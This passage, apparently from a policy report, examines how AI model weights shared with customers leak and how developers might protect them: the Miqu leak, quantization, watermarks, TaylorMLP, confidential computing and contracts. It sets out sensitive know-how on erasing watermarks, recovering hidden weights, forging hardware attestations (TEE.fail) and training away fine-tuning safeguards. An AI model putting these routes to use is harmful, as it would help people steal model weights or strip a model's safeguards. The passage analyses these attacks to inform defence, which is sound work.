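It is harder to produce a fine-tuned model that is entirely 4-bit. *Fine-Tuning Low-Bit Models with Gradient in Quantized Code Space* (2026) reports that Llama-3.2-3B got 65.2% of answers exactly right with a separate 16-bit adapter, close to the 66.2% it got after full 16-bit training. When the adapter was folded into the 4-bit weights, the score fell to zero, the same as before training. A method that trains the 4-bit codes directly reached 67.3%. Someone who doesn't need an entirely 4-bit model can avoid the problem by keeping the adapter as a separate file or saving the whole model at 16 bits.

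Users did both of these things with Miqu. A Hugging Face user called 152334H converted the leaked 5-bit file to 16 bits. *miqu-1-70b-sf* (2024) dates the conversion to January 30, two days after the leak. When 152334H gave both versions the same request, the answers began with the same words and then diverged.

The first fine-tuned versions appeared almost immediately. *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024), a quick experiment by two hobbyists, is dated January 31, the day Mensch confirmed the leak. Backyard AI's *Senku 70B Full GGUF* (2024) dates Senku-70B, a more ambitious version, to February 6.

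ShinojiResearch made *Senku-70B-Full* by training 152334H's conversion of Miqu with one pass through SlimOrca, a public collection of example conversations. Senku scored 85.09 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding, and ShinojiResearch called it the first open-weight model to beat GPT-4 on that test. Its average on six other benchmarks was 75.44, slightly below the converted Miqu's 76.59. It improved at mathematics but did much worse on a test of truthfulness.

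ShinojiResearch trained with QLoRA and loaded the 16-bit conversion back into 4 bits to do it, so the conversion was useful mainly because ordinary training software could open it. The recorded settings also suggest that all the training ran on a single chip. Quantization seems to have caused a delay of at most a few days for people who wanted to adapt Miqu.

152334H released the conversion under a licence that forbade merging it with another model. The conversion's Hugging Face page now lists 50 merges, 25 fine-tuned versions and 13 adapters.

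### Smaller files are easier to leak

Quantizing a customer's copy also makes it easier to steal. At an upload speed of 100 megabits per second, a 140-gigabyte file takes about three hours to send, while a copy quantized to 35 gigabytes takes about 47 minutes. Anyone monitoring the customer's network therefore has less time and less traffic in which to detect the transfer.

More people can also use the smaller file. In the Finnish study, quantizing Llama-3.1-70B to 4 bits cut the memory it needed from 148.2 gigabytes to 53.6, so it would fit on one 80-gigabyte chip. Kadvani and colleagues found that 4-bit models ran 1.35 to 2.12 times as fast as 16-bit ones when handling a single request. The advantage almost disappeared at 256 simultaneous requests, although timings at that load were published for only one model. A quantized leak would therefore mainly benefit people running the model for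 themselves, rather than companies serving it to thousands of users.

A developer that distributes a compact version of its model therefore loses some of the protection that OPT-175B may have had from being so hard to run. The loss is small, because anyone with the 16-bit file can quantize it with free software, as Kurt did with a single command for each format.

Some developers have no higher-precision version to withhold. OpenAI finished training gpt-oss-20b with the weights of its expert sub-networks already in a 4-bit format, and Kadvani and colleagues point out that a 16-bit copy would be no more accurate. To give customers a worse version of such a model, a developer would have to reduce its weights to 3 bits or fewer, or degrade it in some other way.

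Withholding a model entirely protects it better than sharing only a quantized copy. Mensch stressed that Miqu was an old model, and Mistral's newer work didn't leak with it. Neither a careless nor a determined insider can leak a model their employer never received. But early-access customers usually want the newest model, and even an old one can be valuable. The Decoder reported that the quantized Miqu matched or beat Mixtral, then Mistral's strongest openly available model, in most of the community's early tests.

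### A watermark that disappears at 8 bits

*Watermarking LLMs with Weight Quantization* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) proposed hiding a watermark in the difference between a model's full-precision and rounded weights. The altered models output the watermark at full precision but behaved normally at 8 bits.

In its account of the method, *Have You Merged My Model?* (2024) explains that many slightly different full-precision weights round to the same code. Li and colleagues trained the model to produce the watermark but let each weight move at most 0.4 of a rounding step from the centre of its range. A weight changes code only at half a step, so the 8-bit version stayed unchanged. Under the same rule, a weight with the code 2 in the 4-bit example above could move anywhere between 0.114 and 0.171.

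At full precision, the 2.7-billion-weight GPT-Neo answered every test prompt with a message that the user had activated the watermark, and the 7-billion-weight LLaMA did so for 81% of prompts. The 8-bit versions of both models wrote ordinary text.

The idea was to publish a full-precision file that people could use only after quantizing it. That seems a weak restriction now that 8-bit models do nearly as well as 16-bit ones. A recipient could also quantize the file and convert it back to 16-bit, as 152334H did with Miqu. Given how the method works, this should produce an unmarked model ready for fine-tuning.

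Further training also removed most of the watermark. After Li and colleagues trained the marked GPT-Neo on new text, the watermark message appeared for only 2% of prompts. In a version that responded only to a particular trigger, it appeared for 15% of prompts.

A watermark that disappears when someone quantizes the model is nearly the opposite of what a developer needs to trace a leak. Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, a watermark that appears only in the quantized model. LLaMA gave the watermark in response to a secret prompt 81% to 85% of the time at 8 bits, and wrote normally at full precision. This would suit a developer that delivers 16-bit copies and expects any leaked copy to be quantized. But the experiments used only one 8-bit method, and the watermark might not appear in other formats because they round at different points. The developer would also have to plant a different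 message for each customer.

Later schemes put the mark into the quantized weights themselves. With *EmMark* (2024), the developer uses a secret random seed to choose positions in each layer and changes the weights there to encode a signature. The developer reads the signature by comparing the suspect file with the unmarked original. If each bit had an even chance of matching by accident, an unmarked model would match a full 40-bit signature about once in a trillion tries. A developer that delivers only quantized copies could presumably give each customer a different signature. Converting such a copy to 16 bits shouldn't erase the signature, because the conversion keeps the rounded values.

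*AttestLLM* (2025) describes a method for models that run on users' own devices. The method trains a watermark into the model, quantizes the model, and then slightly adjusts some of the quantized weights to repair damage from the rounding.

### Copies that run but resist reuse

*Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024) proposes TaylorMLP, a method meant to give customers a working model without its original weights. It replaces some of the weights with numbers calculated from them.

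Part of each layer in a language model takes an incoming number *z*, adds an offset *b*, passes the sum through a fixed curve *f*, and multiplies the result by a weight *w*. A Taylor series can approximate the curve near a chosen point *z*<sub>0</sub> by adding up terms based on its height, slope, curvature and so on. Wang and colleagues multiply the weight into each of these terms:

*w* · *f*(*z* + *b*) ≈ Θ<sub>0</sub> + Θ<sub>1</sub>(*z* − *z*<sub>0</sub>) + Θ<sub>2</sub>(*z* − *z*<sub>0</sub>)² + … + Θ<sub>*N*</sub>(*z* − *z*<sub>0</sub>)<sup>*N*</sup>

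The developer releases the Θ values and *z*<sub>0</sub> but withholds *w* and *b*. More terms make the answers more accurate, but the model takes longer to compute them. For Llama-3-8B, Wang and colleagues measured this trade-off on four benchmarks:

| Version | Seconds per token | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.031 | 44.0% |
| *N* = 0 | 0.036 | 20.7% |
| *N* = 2 | 0.068 | 43.4% |
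| *N* = 4 | 0.134 | 44.0% |
| *N* = 8 | 0.324 | 44.1% |

With *N* = 4, the model was as accurate as the original but more than four times slower. Wang and colleagues considered this an advantage. A company could try the model on its private data, then ask the developer for the real weights if it wanted to use the model at scale. Someone with a leaked copy would have only the slow version.

They also argued that nobody could recover the hidden weights or fine-tune the model with the usual methods. As evidence, they tried to reconstruct the missing part of Mistral-7B by training it on examples, and the model's average accuracy fell from 46.1% to 7.8%. But this showed only that one way of recovering the weights failed.

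Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, found that TaylorMLP doesn't meet its security goals. They recovered 99.8% to 100% of the hidden weights in six models with up to 13 billion weights, counting a weight as recovered if it was within 1% of the original. Each recovery took less than ten minutes on a computer with no specialised AI chip, and they estimated that it cost no more than $0.22.

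TaylorMLP might still slow down a careless insider's friends, who may not know the weights are recoverable. After a public leak, it would slow people down only until someone uploaded the restored weights.

Yang and colleagues want designers of such schemes to state exactly what an attacker can do and what the scheme must prevent. Designers should then prove that breaking the scheme would require solving a recognised hard problem, and have people try to break it before anyone relies on it. The researchers also point out that hiding the weights isn't enough to keep the model slow, because an attacker might quantize the released version to speed it up or train a faster model to imitate it.

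Some altered copies are meant to prevent one particular kind of reuse. *Defending Unauthorized Model Merging via Dual-Stage Weight Protection* (2025) describes MergeGuard, which rearranges and disturbs a model's weights so that the model works alone but any merge with another model fails. Its designers tried to defeat it in two ways, and both failed. Those tests provide some evidence that it works, but people trying to break it might learn more than its designers did, as happened with TaylorMLP.

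Defences against fine-tuning have a longer record, but it is not encouraging. They alter a model so that training it on harmful material does not remove its safeguards. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) surveyed fifteen of these defences and tested six on four models, running the harmful training for longer than the original tests had. Most of the resistance wore off, though one defence held up on one model, and in some cases the attacker removed the safeguards only by making the model less capable in general. Someone who has the weights can keep training for as long as they can pay for the computing.

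A developer can also encrypt the weights. *CryptoTensors* (2025) describes a file format that does this, so that someone who copies the file without the key can't load it. This would help if a careless insider left the file in a public folder or sent it to a friend, as long as the key wasn't included. It does much less against a determined insider at the customer, because the customer's computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and on an ordinary machine an administrator can read them from memory.

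## Can protected hardware let a customer run a model without being able to copy it?

Confidential computing is meant to keep a model's weights hidden from the customer's own administrators even while the model is running, which ordinary encryption can't do. Google sells Gemini to customers this way, and it would probably have stopped the employee who leaked Miqu. It might not stop a hardware engineer, because researchers showed in October 2025 that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the protection with less than $1,000 of equipment.

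### How the key reaches the machine

A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and delivers the file. The customer can copy the file but can't use it.
2. The customer's machine starts the developer's software in a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off part of the computer whose memory the processor encrypts.
3. The processor computes a hash of that software, which would change if anyone altered it, and signs the hash with a secret key that the chipmaker vouches for. This signed report is the attestation. The GPUs, the chips that do most of the model's calculations, provide their own.
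4. The developer checks that the signatures come from genuine chips and that the hash matches the software it approved. It then sends the decryption key over a connection that ends inside the confidential virtual machine.
5. The software decrypts the weights, loads them into the GPUs and starts taking requests. The customer's staff see only what goes in and what comes out.

The developer can also have a third party check the attestation. *Verifiable, private AI* (Lugani and Narjala, 2026) describes a Google Cloud service in which Intel can verify the attestation before anyone releases a key, so customers don't have to rely on Google's own assurances about the state of its machines.

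The scheme depends on keeping the signing key in step 3 secret, because anyone with a valid key could forge a convincing report for an unprotected machine.

Attestation also shows only which software is running, and that software may have bugs. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) compares two Intel technologies: SGX, which protects a single program, and TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. TDX is much easier to use, but a developer that uses it has to trust far more code. A flaw anywhere in that code could expose the weights, even on a machine that passes attestation.

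Homomorphic encryption could in principle let a computer run a model without decrypting its weights. Chrapek and colleagues say it can take up to 10,000 times as much computing time as ordinary computation, which makes it too slow for language models.

### Who has to trust whom

Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains that protected chips separate the roles of running the chip, securing it, and controlling the data on it. When a hospital rents protected machines, the cloud company runs the chips, the chipmaker secures them, and the hospital controls the data, so the hospital doesn't have to trust the cloud company not to look at the data.

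Protected hardware is meant to let a developer put a model on a customer's premises without having to trust the customer, much as a hospital might use it to process data on a cloud company's machines without having to trust that company. The developer still has to trust the companies that made the processor and the GPUs, whoever checks the attestation, and its own software.

The customer has to trust the developer too, because it runs software it can't inspect alongside its most sensitive data. Suppliers tend to emphasise protecting the customer's data. In *NVIDIA and Google Partnership Gains Momentum*, Nvidia's Kumar presents confidential computing as a way to protect customers' prompts and fine-tuning data. Google Cloud's *Gemini on Google Distributed Cloud connected API documentation* also lists the model's weights as protected.

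Outside testers can benefit from a similar arrangement. *Google DeepMind Seals Gemini Test to Protect Benchmarks* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite behind a cryptographic barrier designed to protect both the confidential test questions and the weights. This would suit researchers who need only a model's answers.

### Gemini on customers' premises

Google announced in April 2025 that it would offer Gemini on customers' own sites through Google Distributed Cloud, its product for running Google's cloud software outside Google's data centres. *Bringing Gemini and Google Agentspace to you on-premises* (Shirodkar, 2025) described a partnership with Nvidia to run the model on its Blackwell GPUs. TechTarget's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro extends on-prem GenAI support* called Gemini the first proprietary frontier model that companies would be able to run on-premises,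 and noted that OpenAI and Anthropic didn't support this for their latest models. Anthropic has since entered this market through Amazon's cloud company, AWS.

Google Distributed Cloud has two versions, according to *New innovations in Google Distributed Cloud* (Sambi, 2026). The air-gapped version, which has no connection to outside networks, runs on hardware that Google supplies. The connected version runs on the customer's own hardware, and Google manages the software remotely. The air-gapped version went on general sale on August 27, 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Early customers included three Singaporean government agencies and the Japanese telecoms company KDDI.

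Google Cloud's *how it works* describes the connected version. The customer buys a particular Dell server with two Intel processors and eight Nvidia H200 GPUs, from the Hopper generation that preceded Blackwell. The customer gives Google the server's service tag and other identifying details, then books a visit from a Google technician, who installs the software. Gemini runs in confidential virtual machines, which use an Intel attestation service.

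The server has to stay in constant contact with Google. If the connection fails for more than 30 minutes in a row, the confidential virtual machines shut down until the connection is restored. Google can presumably also cut off a customer this way, by refusing to answer the server. Mistral had no such power over Miqu, although a shutdown wouldn't affect weights that someone had already extracted.

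The documentation lists only one model for this version, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is smaller than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sambi announced previews of newer Flash models on Blackwell in April 2026. Someone who broke into one of these servers would therefore get a Flash model rather than the most capable Gemini.

The hardware also limits what a developer can deliver. Eight H200s have about 1.1 terabytes of memory in total, so a model the size of Inkling would fit at 4 bits per weight but not at 16.

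### What changes at an air-gapped site

A server at an air-gapped site can't request a key from the developer. Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* instructs customers to download the software elsewhere, carry it in on a portable drive and compare a checksum. The checksum would reveal a damaged or altered file, but it gives Google no information about the machine that will run the software.

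The developer can inspect the machine and load the key before it is air-gapped, or install a verifier at the site that checks attestations and releases the key locally. Either way, everything needed to decrypt the weights is in the customer's building, and the developer can't revoke the key from outside.

A key that expires after, say, 90 days would restore some control, as long as the customer couldn't turn back the clock the hardware relies on. But someone would have to deliver a new key every 90 days, and if the courier were late, a system that a bank or ministry depends on would stop working.

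Power cuts create a similar problem. If the machine loses the key when the power fails, someone may have to visit a remote site before it can use the model again. If the machine keeps the key in some protected form, it can restart by itself, even if it has been stolen.

A live connection lets the developer check the machine and switch it off, but a classified site can't allow one. Other customers may also not want the supplier to be able to switch the machine off. In *Google 將 Gemini 引進主權雲 斷網仍可獨立運作一年*, 葉 (2026) reported in November that Google plans to put Gemini on Google Cloud Dedicated, which local partners run for European companies and public bodies. A partner can run that system for up to 12 months without a connection to Google and can block Google's updates. Google hasn't given a launch date for Gemini there, and it could still set a shorter offline limit for the model than for the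 rest of the system.

### Cirrascale's appliance

In April 2026, Cirrascale, a cloud company in San Diego, began offering Gemini on a Dell server with eight Nvidia GPUs. Customers can keep the server in Cirrascale's data centres or their own. Cirrascale (2026) advertises connected and fully air-gapped versions.

Cirrascale's chief executive, Dave Driggers, said in VentureBeat's *Google’s Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) that the model exists only in volatile memory, which loses its contents when the power goes off. He said that if someone violates the confidential computing rules, the machine shuts down and records a marker, and then has to go back to Cirrascale, Dell or Google. Network World's *Cirrascale to offer on-prem Google Gemini models* (2026) carried much the same account from the company.

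This is a seller's description of its own product, and neither article mentions an outside test. Such tests are fairly rare for this kind of product. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 120 studies of security in AI services and found that researchers tested defences on real commercial services at less than half the rate they tested attacks.

Driggers also didn't explain what the machine can detect. Software can detect changes to other software, but detecting a device that only reads the memory is harder and would probably require sensors in the case.

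The claim about volatile memory may apply only to the decrypted model. Google's specification for its connected servers includes six large drives that hold data for the confidential virtual machines. That data could well include an encrypted copy of the weights, which a thief could not use without the key.

The server has to connect to Google briefly over a private link to install a new version of Gemini. If a customer can't allow that connection, Cirrascale removes the server, wipes it and brings another one. Replacing servers this way gives Google back some of the control it loses at an air-gapped site, because a customer that breaks the rules can keep using its current model but won't get the next one.

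### The cost in speed

Chrapek and colleagues measured how much confidential computing slows a model down. They rented an Nvidia H100, a Hopper GPU, from Microsoft's cloud and ran the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 on it. With confidential computing on, the GPU produced 4.4% to 7.5% fewer tokens per second. A customer would need about 5% to 8% more GPUs to make up the difference.

The loss was smallest when the GPU handled long prompts or many requests at once. Much of the overhead comes from sending encrypted data between the processor and the GPU and from starting each calculation, and this overhead matters less when each calculation is larger.

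They also tested Intel processors without a GPU:

| Hardware | Slowdown on Llama 2 |
|---|---|
| One Nvidia H100 | 4.4% to 7.5% |
| One Intel processor, SGX | 4.8% to 6.2% |
| One Intel processor, TDX | 5.5% to 10.7% |
| Two Intel processors, TDX | 12.1% to 23.8% |

These figures may understate the slowdown for a frontier model, which needs several GPUs. The direct links between H100s are unprotected, so confidential data has to go through the host computer instead. For joining several single-GPU machines, Chrapek and colleagues cited a limit of 3 gigabytes per second with protection, compared with 40 without it.

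*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) cites earlier work that found latency, the time a user waits for a response, rose by about 10% to 20%. This is consistent with the H100 figures, which measure total output. A company that summarises documents overnight would care about total output, but one that runs a voice assistant would notice the added latency.

Even a 20% slowdown is small compared with the benefit of protecting a frontier model, so speed is unlikely to be the main reason for a developer to reject confidential computing.

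### What TEE.fail broke

The most serious published attack on these systems is TEE.fail, named after trusted execution environments, another term for protected areas of a chip. Chuang, Seto and colleagues first disclosed the attack in October 2025 and summarise it in *TEE.fail* (2026). They built a device that observes traffic between a server's processor and its memory. With it, they obtained the secret key that an Intel machine uses to authenticate its attestations, even though Intel's checks rated the machine as fully up to date.

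With that key, the researchers could sign a false attestation for any machine. They passed Nvidia's GPU attestation while running AI workloads with no protection. They also extracted secret keys from a confidential virtual machine on one of AMD's newest server processors, despite a feature AMD had added to block earlier attacks.

Previous work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The researchers spent less than $1,000, using second-hand parts that a hobbyist could assemble. The attack requires physical access to the server. According to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press report from that month, the attacker must also control the server's operating system, and the attack takes three minutes.

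Chuang and colleagues' work suggests how a customer might copy a model's weights, though the researchers didn't steal any themselves. A developer releases the decryption key to any machine with a valid attestation, so a customer that could forge an attestation might receive the key on an unprotected machine and save a readable copy of the model.

Google's connected version of Gemini runs on fifth-generation Intel Xeon processors and uses SGX for attestation, and the researchers broke SGX on that generation. They didn't test Google's product, which may have other defences. For example, Google knows the identity of every server it has approved, so it could refuse an attestation that seemed to come from any other server. That wouldn't stop a customer who attacked an approved server.

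The chipmakers don't regard these physical attacks as a failure of their products. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) notes that the researchers had extended their work to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and the newer Xeon 6, and repeats that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix, and Nvidia also excludes physical attacks.

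### When the customer owns the building

Schneier rejects the chipmakers' defence, arguing that an attacker with physical access is "exactly the threat model" these chips are supposed to address.

The chipmakers have a reasonable case when someone rents a server from a large cloud company. Strangers can't walk into the company's data centres, and the company would lose a lot of business if its employees attacked customers' machines. Chuang and colleagues explain that server chips rely on the operator for physical security. But when a model runs on the customer's premises, the operator is the customer, whom the developer wants to keep away from the weights.

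The remedies Chuang and colleagues describe have the same limitation. Some services now check that a protected machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors they know are in safe places. These checks stop someone from passing off a machine at home as one in the cloud, but they don't stop a customer that keeps an approved machine on its own premises.

Customers also have innocent reasons to open the server. Google Cloud's *Overview of Gemini on GDC connected API* makes the customer responsible for maintaining its hardware, and replacing a faulty memory module is ordinary maintenance. A developer could require sealed cases, cameras and at least two people present for any work on the server. It could also keep the server away from the customer's staff, in a data centre run by Cirrascale or a similar company, but it would then have to trust that company's technicians.

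Protected hardware works better against a careless insider than any watermark or altered copy, because the only file the insider can reach is encrypted. The protection works even if the insider forgets the rules or doesn't fear being caught.

A determined insider who only manages the server remotely would also struggle to copy the model, unless the software has a bug. The danger comes from someone who has both physical access to the machine and control of its operating system, or from two colleagues who have both between them. Few people at a customer are likely to have that access, but they include the administrators the hardware is supposed to keep out. They would also need more skill than copying a file takes, though a company that set out to steal the model could hire someone with that skill.

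Protected hardware doesn't stop a customer from collecting the model's answers and training an imitation on them. When the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can look for suspicious patterns in the requests, but it can't see requests made at an air-gapped site.

### New hardware in 2026

TEE.fail exploits the weaker encryption that chipmakers adopted so that server chips could protect a terabyte of memory. Earlier PC chips protected at most 512 megabytes. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel says an update can't change how its current processors encrypt memory. The researchers therefore expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future.

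Newer machines don't necessarily solve the problem. In June 2026, Lugani and Narjala announced a preview of confidential servers with Blackwell GPUs and fifth-generation AMD processors, the generation that Chuang and colleagues had attacked. They also said confidential servers with Intel's Xeon 6 were coming soon, and Intel had already named Xeon 6 in its notice about TEE.fail.

Chipmakers sometimes fix physical weaknesses that they consider out of scope. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists updates from December 2025 for a different flaw that also required physical access, which AMD called an additional layer of defence. AMD may have fixed this one because it could do so with an update.

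Chrapek and colleagues found that the H100 GPU doesn't encrypt its memory, so the weights are stored there in readable form behind access controls. They expected Blackwell to add encryption, but couldn't test it because no cloud company offered those chips in confidential mode. In 2026, Jain and colleagues described the memory of both generations as unencrypted. If they are right, someone who could probe a GPU's memory directly could recover the weights without forging an attestation. This would probably be much harder than the TEE.fail attack, because a GPU's memory is built into the same package as the chip and doesn't plug into a slot.

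CloakLM, a system proposed by Jain and colleagues, is meant to make a stolen copy of a machine's memory less useful. Ordinary software stores a model's weights in long, regular blocks, so they are easy to recognise in a raw copy of the memory. CloakLM scatters the weights and shuffles their order, and the model still runs at nearly full speed. The researchers describe their goal as making theft harder rather than guaranteeing secrecy. They assume that the attacker doesn't control the host's operating system, so CloakLM wouldn't stop an administrator who did. It could still help against a technician who has physical access to the hardware but can't log in.

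### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

The known protections for OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos are its guarded delivery and the laboratory's classified network. An employee who wanted to leak the weights couldn't upload them from that network. They would have to carry a drive out past guards and risk prison as well as their job.

These precautions should be very effective against a careless insider, because it is hard to share a file from a classified network by accident, but they are less certain to stop a determined one. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor with administrator access, took a huge number of classified documents from the US National Security Agency.

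Public accounts of the deployment don't establish how many administrators can read the file, or whether the hardware keeps it encrypted while the model runs. If the hardware doesn't, OpenAI is relying on the laboratory to choose those administrators well and monitor them.

OpenAI also has to trust the laboratory as an institution. A nuclear weapons laboratory that decided to extract the weights would have far better equipment and expertise than the hobbyists Chuang and colleagues had in mind. Protected chips would add little against such a laboratory, but they could still stop one of its administrators from acting alone.

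A site can use both guards and protected chips. Shirodkar noted in 2025 that Google's air-gapped product already had authorisation for US government work at the Secret and Top Secret levels. At a site doing such work, the chips make it hard for an administrator to read the weights through software, and the guards make it hard to bring in equipment for a physical attack.

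## Do contracts, vetting and the threat of being identified restrain recipients?

When a customer's staff can read a model's weights, the developer has to trust them not to copy the file. The developer can choose its customers carefully, require them by contract to keep the file private, and warn them that it can tell whose copy leaked. Film studios have long done the same with preview copies of unreleased films, and many of those copies leaked anyway.

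### What recipients promise

Early-access contracts are mostly confidential, so the best public examples come from research. In 2019 OpenAI was holding back the largest version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It shared GPT-2 with four outside partners: Cornell University, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin, according to OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*.

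Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) summarised OpenAI's contract with its partners in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. Each partner could use the model only for the purposes listed in its own exhibit to the contract. Partners had to update OpenAI on their research every four weeks, write a final report, and send OpenAI any paper for a safety review 30 days before submitting it to a publisher.

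Meta's licence for LLaMA and Google's terms for AlphaFold 3, its model of biological molecules, ask less of recipients:

| | GPT-2 partners | LLaMA | AlphaFold 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | Research purposes agreed with each partner | Noncommercial research | Noncommercial work by noncommercial organisations |
| Passing the weights on | Not to any third party | Licence is personal, with no sublicensing | Only within the recipient's organisation |
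| Reporting | Every four weeks, plus a final report | None | None on the application form, but Google keeps download records |

Meta's *LLaMA License Agreement* was surprisingly loose about copying. It allowed a researcher to "reproduce, distribute, and create derivative works" for noncommercial research, and required anyone who distributed copies to attach the licence. Posting the weights on 4chan is hard to describe as research, so Meta would probably have had a good claim against an approved researcher who did that. A researcher who emailed the file to a colleague at another university would have had a better defence. A developer that doesn't want recipients to share its weights should say so in one plain sentence, as Google did for AlphaFold 3.

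Meta's licence ended automatically if the researcher broke it, but it didn't require them to delete the file. The *ImpACT License High Risk* from the Allen Institute for AI (AI2), a nonprofit laboratory, requires the recipient to "immediately delete all copies" when the agreement ends and to answer AI2's questions about any models derived from them. A developer can't easily check that a former customer has deleted every copy, and the customer may forget a backup or lie.

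The LLaMA licence also lacked three terms that would make sense in a contract for valuable weights: a list of machines allowed to hold the file, a right for the developer to inspect them, and a duty to report leaks promptly. Prompt notice is probably the most useful, because the developer may otherwise learn of a leak from strangers after thousands of people have the file. But a customer that faces ruin over any leak has a strong reason to keep quiet. A contract could counter this by reducing liability for customers that report a leak within, say, 24 hours.

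The GPT-2 agreement allowed OpenAI to end the partnership early if a partner committed a serious breach and failed to fix it within 30 days of written notice. A 30-day period to fix a breach makes sense for a late report but not for a leak, which nobody can undo.

Financial liability is hard to use as a deterrent. The GPT-2 partners accepted unlimited liability, while OpenAI's own was tightly limited. Unlimited liability matters much less to a start-up with a few months' cash than to a university with buildings and an endowment. The developer would also have to prove its loss, and Meta couldn't have pointed to lost sales because it gave LLaMA away. A contract can set the damages in advance, and courts generally enforce the sum if it is a reasonable estimate of the harm rather than a punishment. Meta's licence set no such sum, though it did make researchers cover Meta's losses from legal claims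 that resulted from their breaches.

### Whom the contract binds

If a company signs the contract and an employee copies the weights, the developer can sue the company. The employee usually hasn't promised the developer anything, so the developer has to rely on the company to discipline them or find another legal claim. LLaMA's licence covered the researcher who clicked "I Accept", or their employer if they were accepting on its behalf. A developer can get a direct promise from individuals by asking each administrator with access to the weights to sign a separate undertaking.

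A stranger who downloads a leaked copy has not agreed to any terms. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, point out that terms of use can bind only people who deal with the AI company, and that users regularly re-upload models with the terms changed or missing. In one case they describe, Meta accused Bright Data of breaking Facebook's and Instagram's terms by collecting data from the sites. The court rejected the claim because Bright Data could reach the public pages without logging in. Someone who gets weights from a torrent is in a similar position because they can also get them without accepting the terms.

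Meta tried to bind people who hadn't agreed to its licence directly by writing that anyone who used LLaMA accepted the terms. But most US courts require reasonable notice of the terms, according to Henderson and Lemley, and a torrent of the weights need not include that notice. A developer has to turn to copyright or trade-secret law against people with whom it has no contract.

Even a claim against the customer who signed may fail in the United States. Federal copyright law overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and a promise not to copy a file closely resembles copyright protection. Courts disagree about how broadly this rule applies. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court in Chicago held that a simple two-party contract differs from copyright because it depends on the parties' agreement. Many courts follow that ruling.

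The appeals court in New York disagreed with *ProCD* in a dispute between Google and Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics. Genius didn't own the lyrics, so it argued that Google had broken its terms of use by copying the transcriptions. The court rejected this as a copyright claim presented as a contract claim. Henderson and Lemley doubt that model weights qualify for copyright at all, so a developer could be in much the same position as Genius. They add that the federal appeals court covering California, whose law Meta chose for the LLaMA licence, may also be moving away from *ProCD*.

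Henderson and Lemley focus mainly on standard terms that anyone accepts by using a product. A negotiated contract is probably safer, particularly if it includes duties that have little to do with copying, such as keeping access logs, reporting leaks and deleting the file on request. The developer could then enforce those duties even if a court refused to enforce the ban on copying.

### Choosing who gets a copy

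Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* request form is an example of light vetting. It asks for the applicant's name, work email address and country, and their organisation's name, country and website. Google aims to respond within two to three business days and can refuse anyone. These details are enough to check that an applicant belongs to a real university, but two or three days leave little time to find out whether they are trustworthy.

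AlphaGenome is a Google model that analyses DNA. Its *Model Terms of Use* require recipients of the weights to warrant that their application is accurate and that Google hasn't previously ended their access for breaking its terms. This is useful because someone who misuses the model through the API can lose the chance to get the weights. Other developers could go further and require every customer to use the API for six months before receiving them.

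Vetting an organisation does little to screen its employees. Mistral chose the customer whose employee leaked Miqu, and may have had no reason to suspect that company. Careless insiders are harder to screen out than determined ones. Background checks might reveal a determined insider's debts or ties to a competitor, but a careless insider can be an enthusiastic engineer with a clean record, the sort of person a customer would put on the project.

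AlphaFold 3 also provides a rare public example of a developer marking each recipient's copy. Every file contains a unique identifier linked to the application, and applicants learn this before they apply. Google may keep the application and the download records for an extended period to investigate breaches. Google doesn't explain on the form how the identifier works. If it is only a label attached to the file, converting the weights to another format could remove it. Even then, the warning may deter people who can't tell whether they have removed the mark.

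Some universities have stricter rules than Google requires. Google lets recipients share the weights within their organisation, but Boston University tells every AlphaFold 3 user on its shared computing cluster to request and use a personal copy. Monash University also tells users to request their own weights from Google, so that they understand the legal limits. A leaked file from either university should therefore point to one person instead of the whole institution.

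If a hundred users each have their own copy, any of those copies could end up in a folder with the wrong permissions. That risk may be acceptable for a specialised scientific model, but for a frontier model it would be safer to let staff query a single copy.

### Limits inside the customer

A developer can use the contract to require that the customer keep only one copy of the weights file, name the people who may read it, and log every time they do. The contract can also require two people to approve each export.

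Keeping fewer copies is the most effective of these measures against careless insiders, because they can't leave a file in a public folder if they don't have access to it. Requiring a second approval also helps, because a colleague may ask why anyone needs to move two terabytes of weights. Logs help less, because people who don't think they are doing anything wrong have no reason to worry about being recorded.

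A determined insider may worry a lot about logs unless they can edit them. A two-person rule forces the insider to find an accomplice or deceive a colleague. Neither measure helps if the insider can take a backup drive that nobody recorded as holding a copy of the weights.

The threat of being identified works only if four things are likely to happen in turn: the developer learns of the leak, the mark survives, the customer's records point to one person, and someone takes action against that person. To use invented numbers, if each had an 80% chance, the leaker would face consequences about 41% of the time. If the leaker knew how to remove the mark and it survived only 10% of the time, that would drop to about 5%. A good watermark alone may therefore not deter someone who considers these odds, and a careless insider probably won't consider them.

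### How well people follow licence terms

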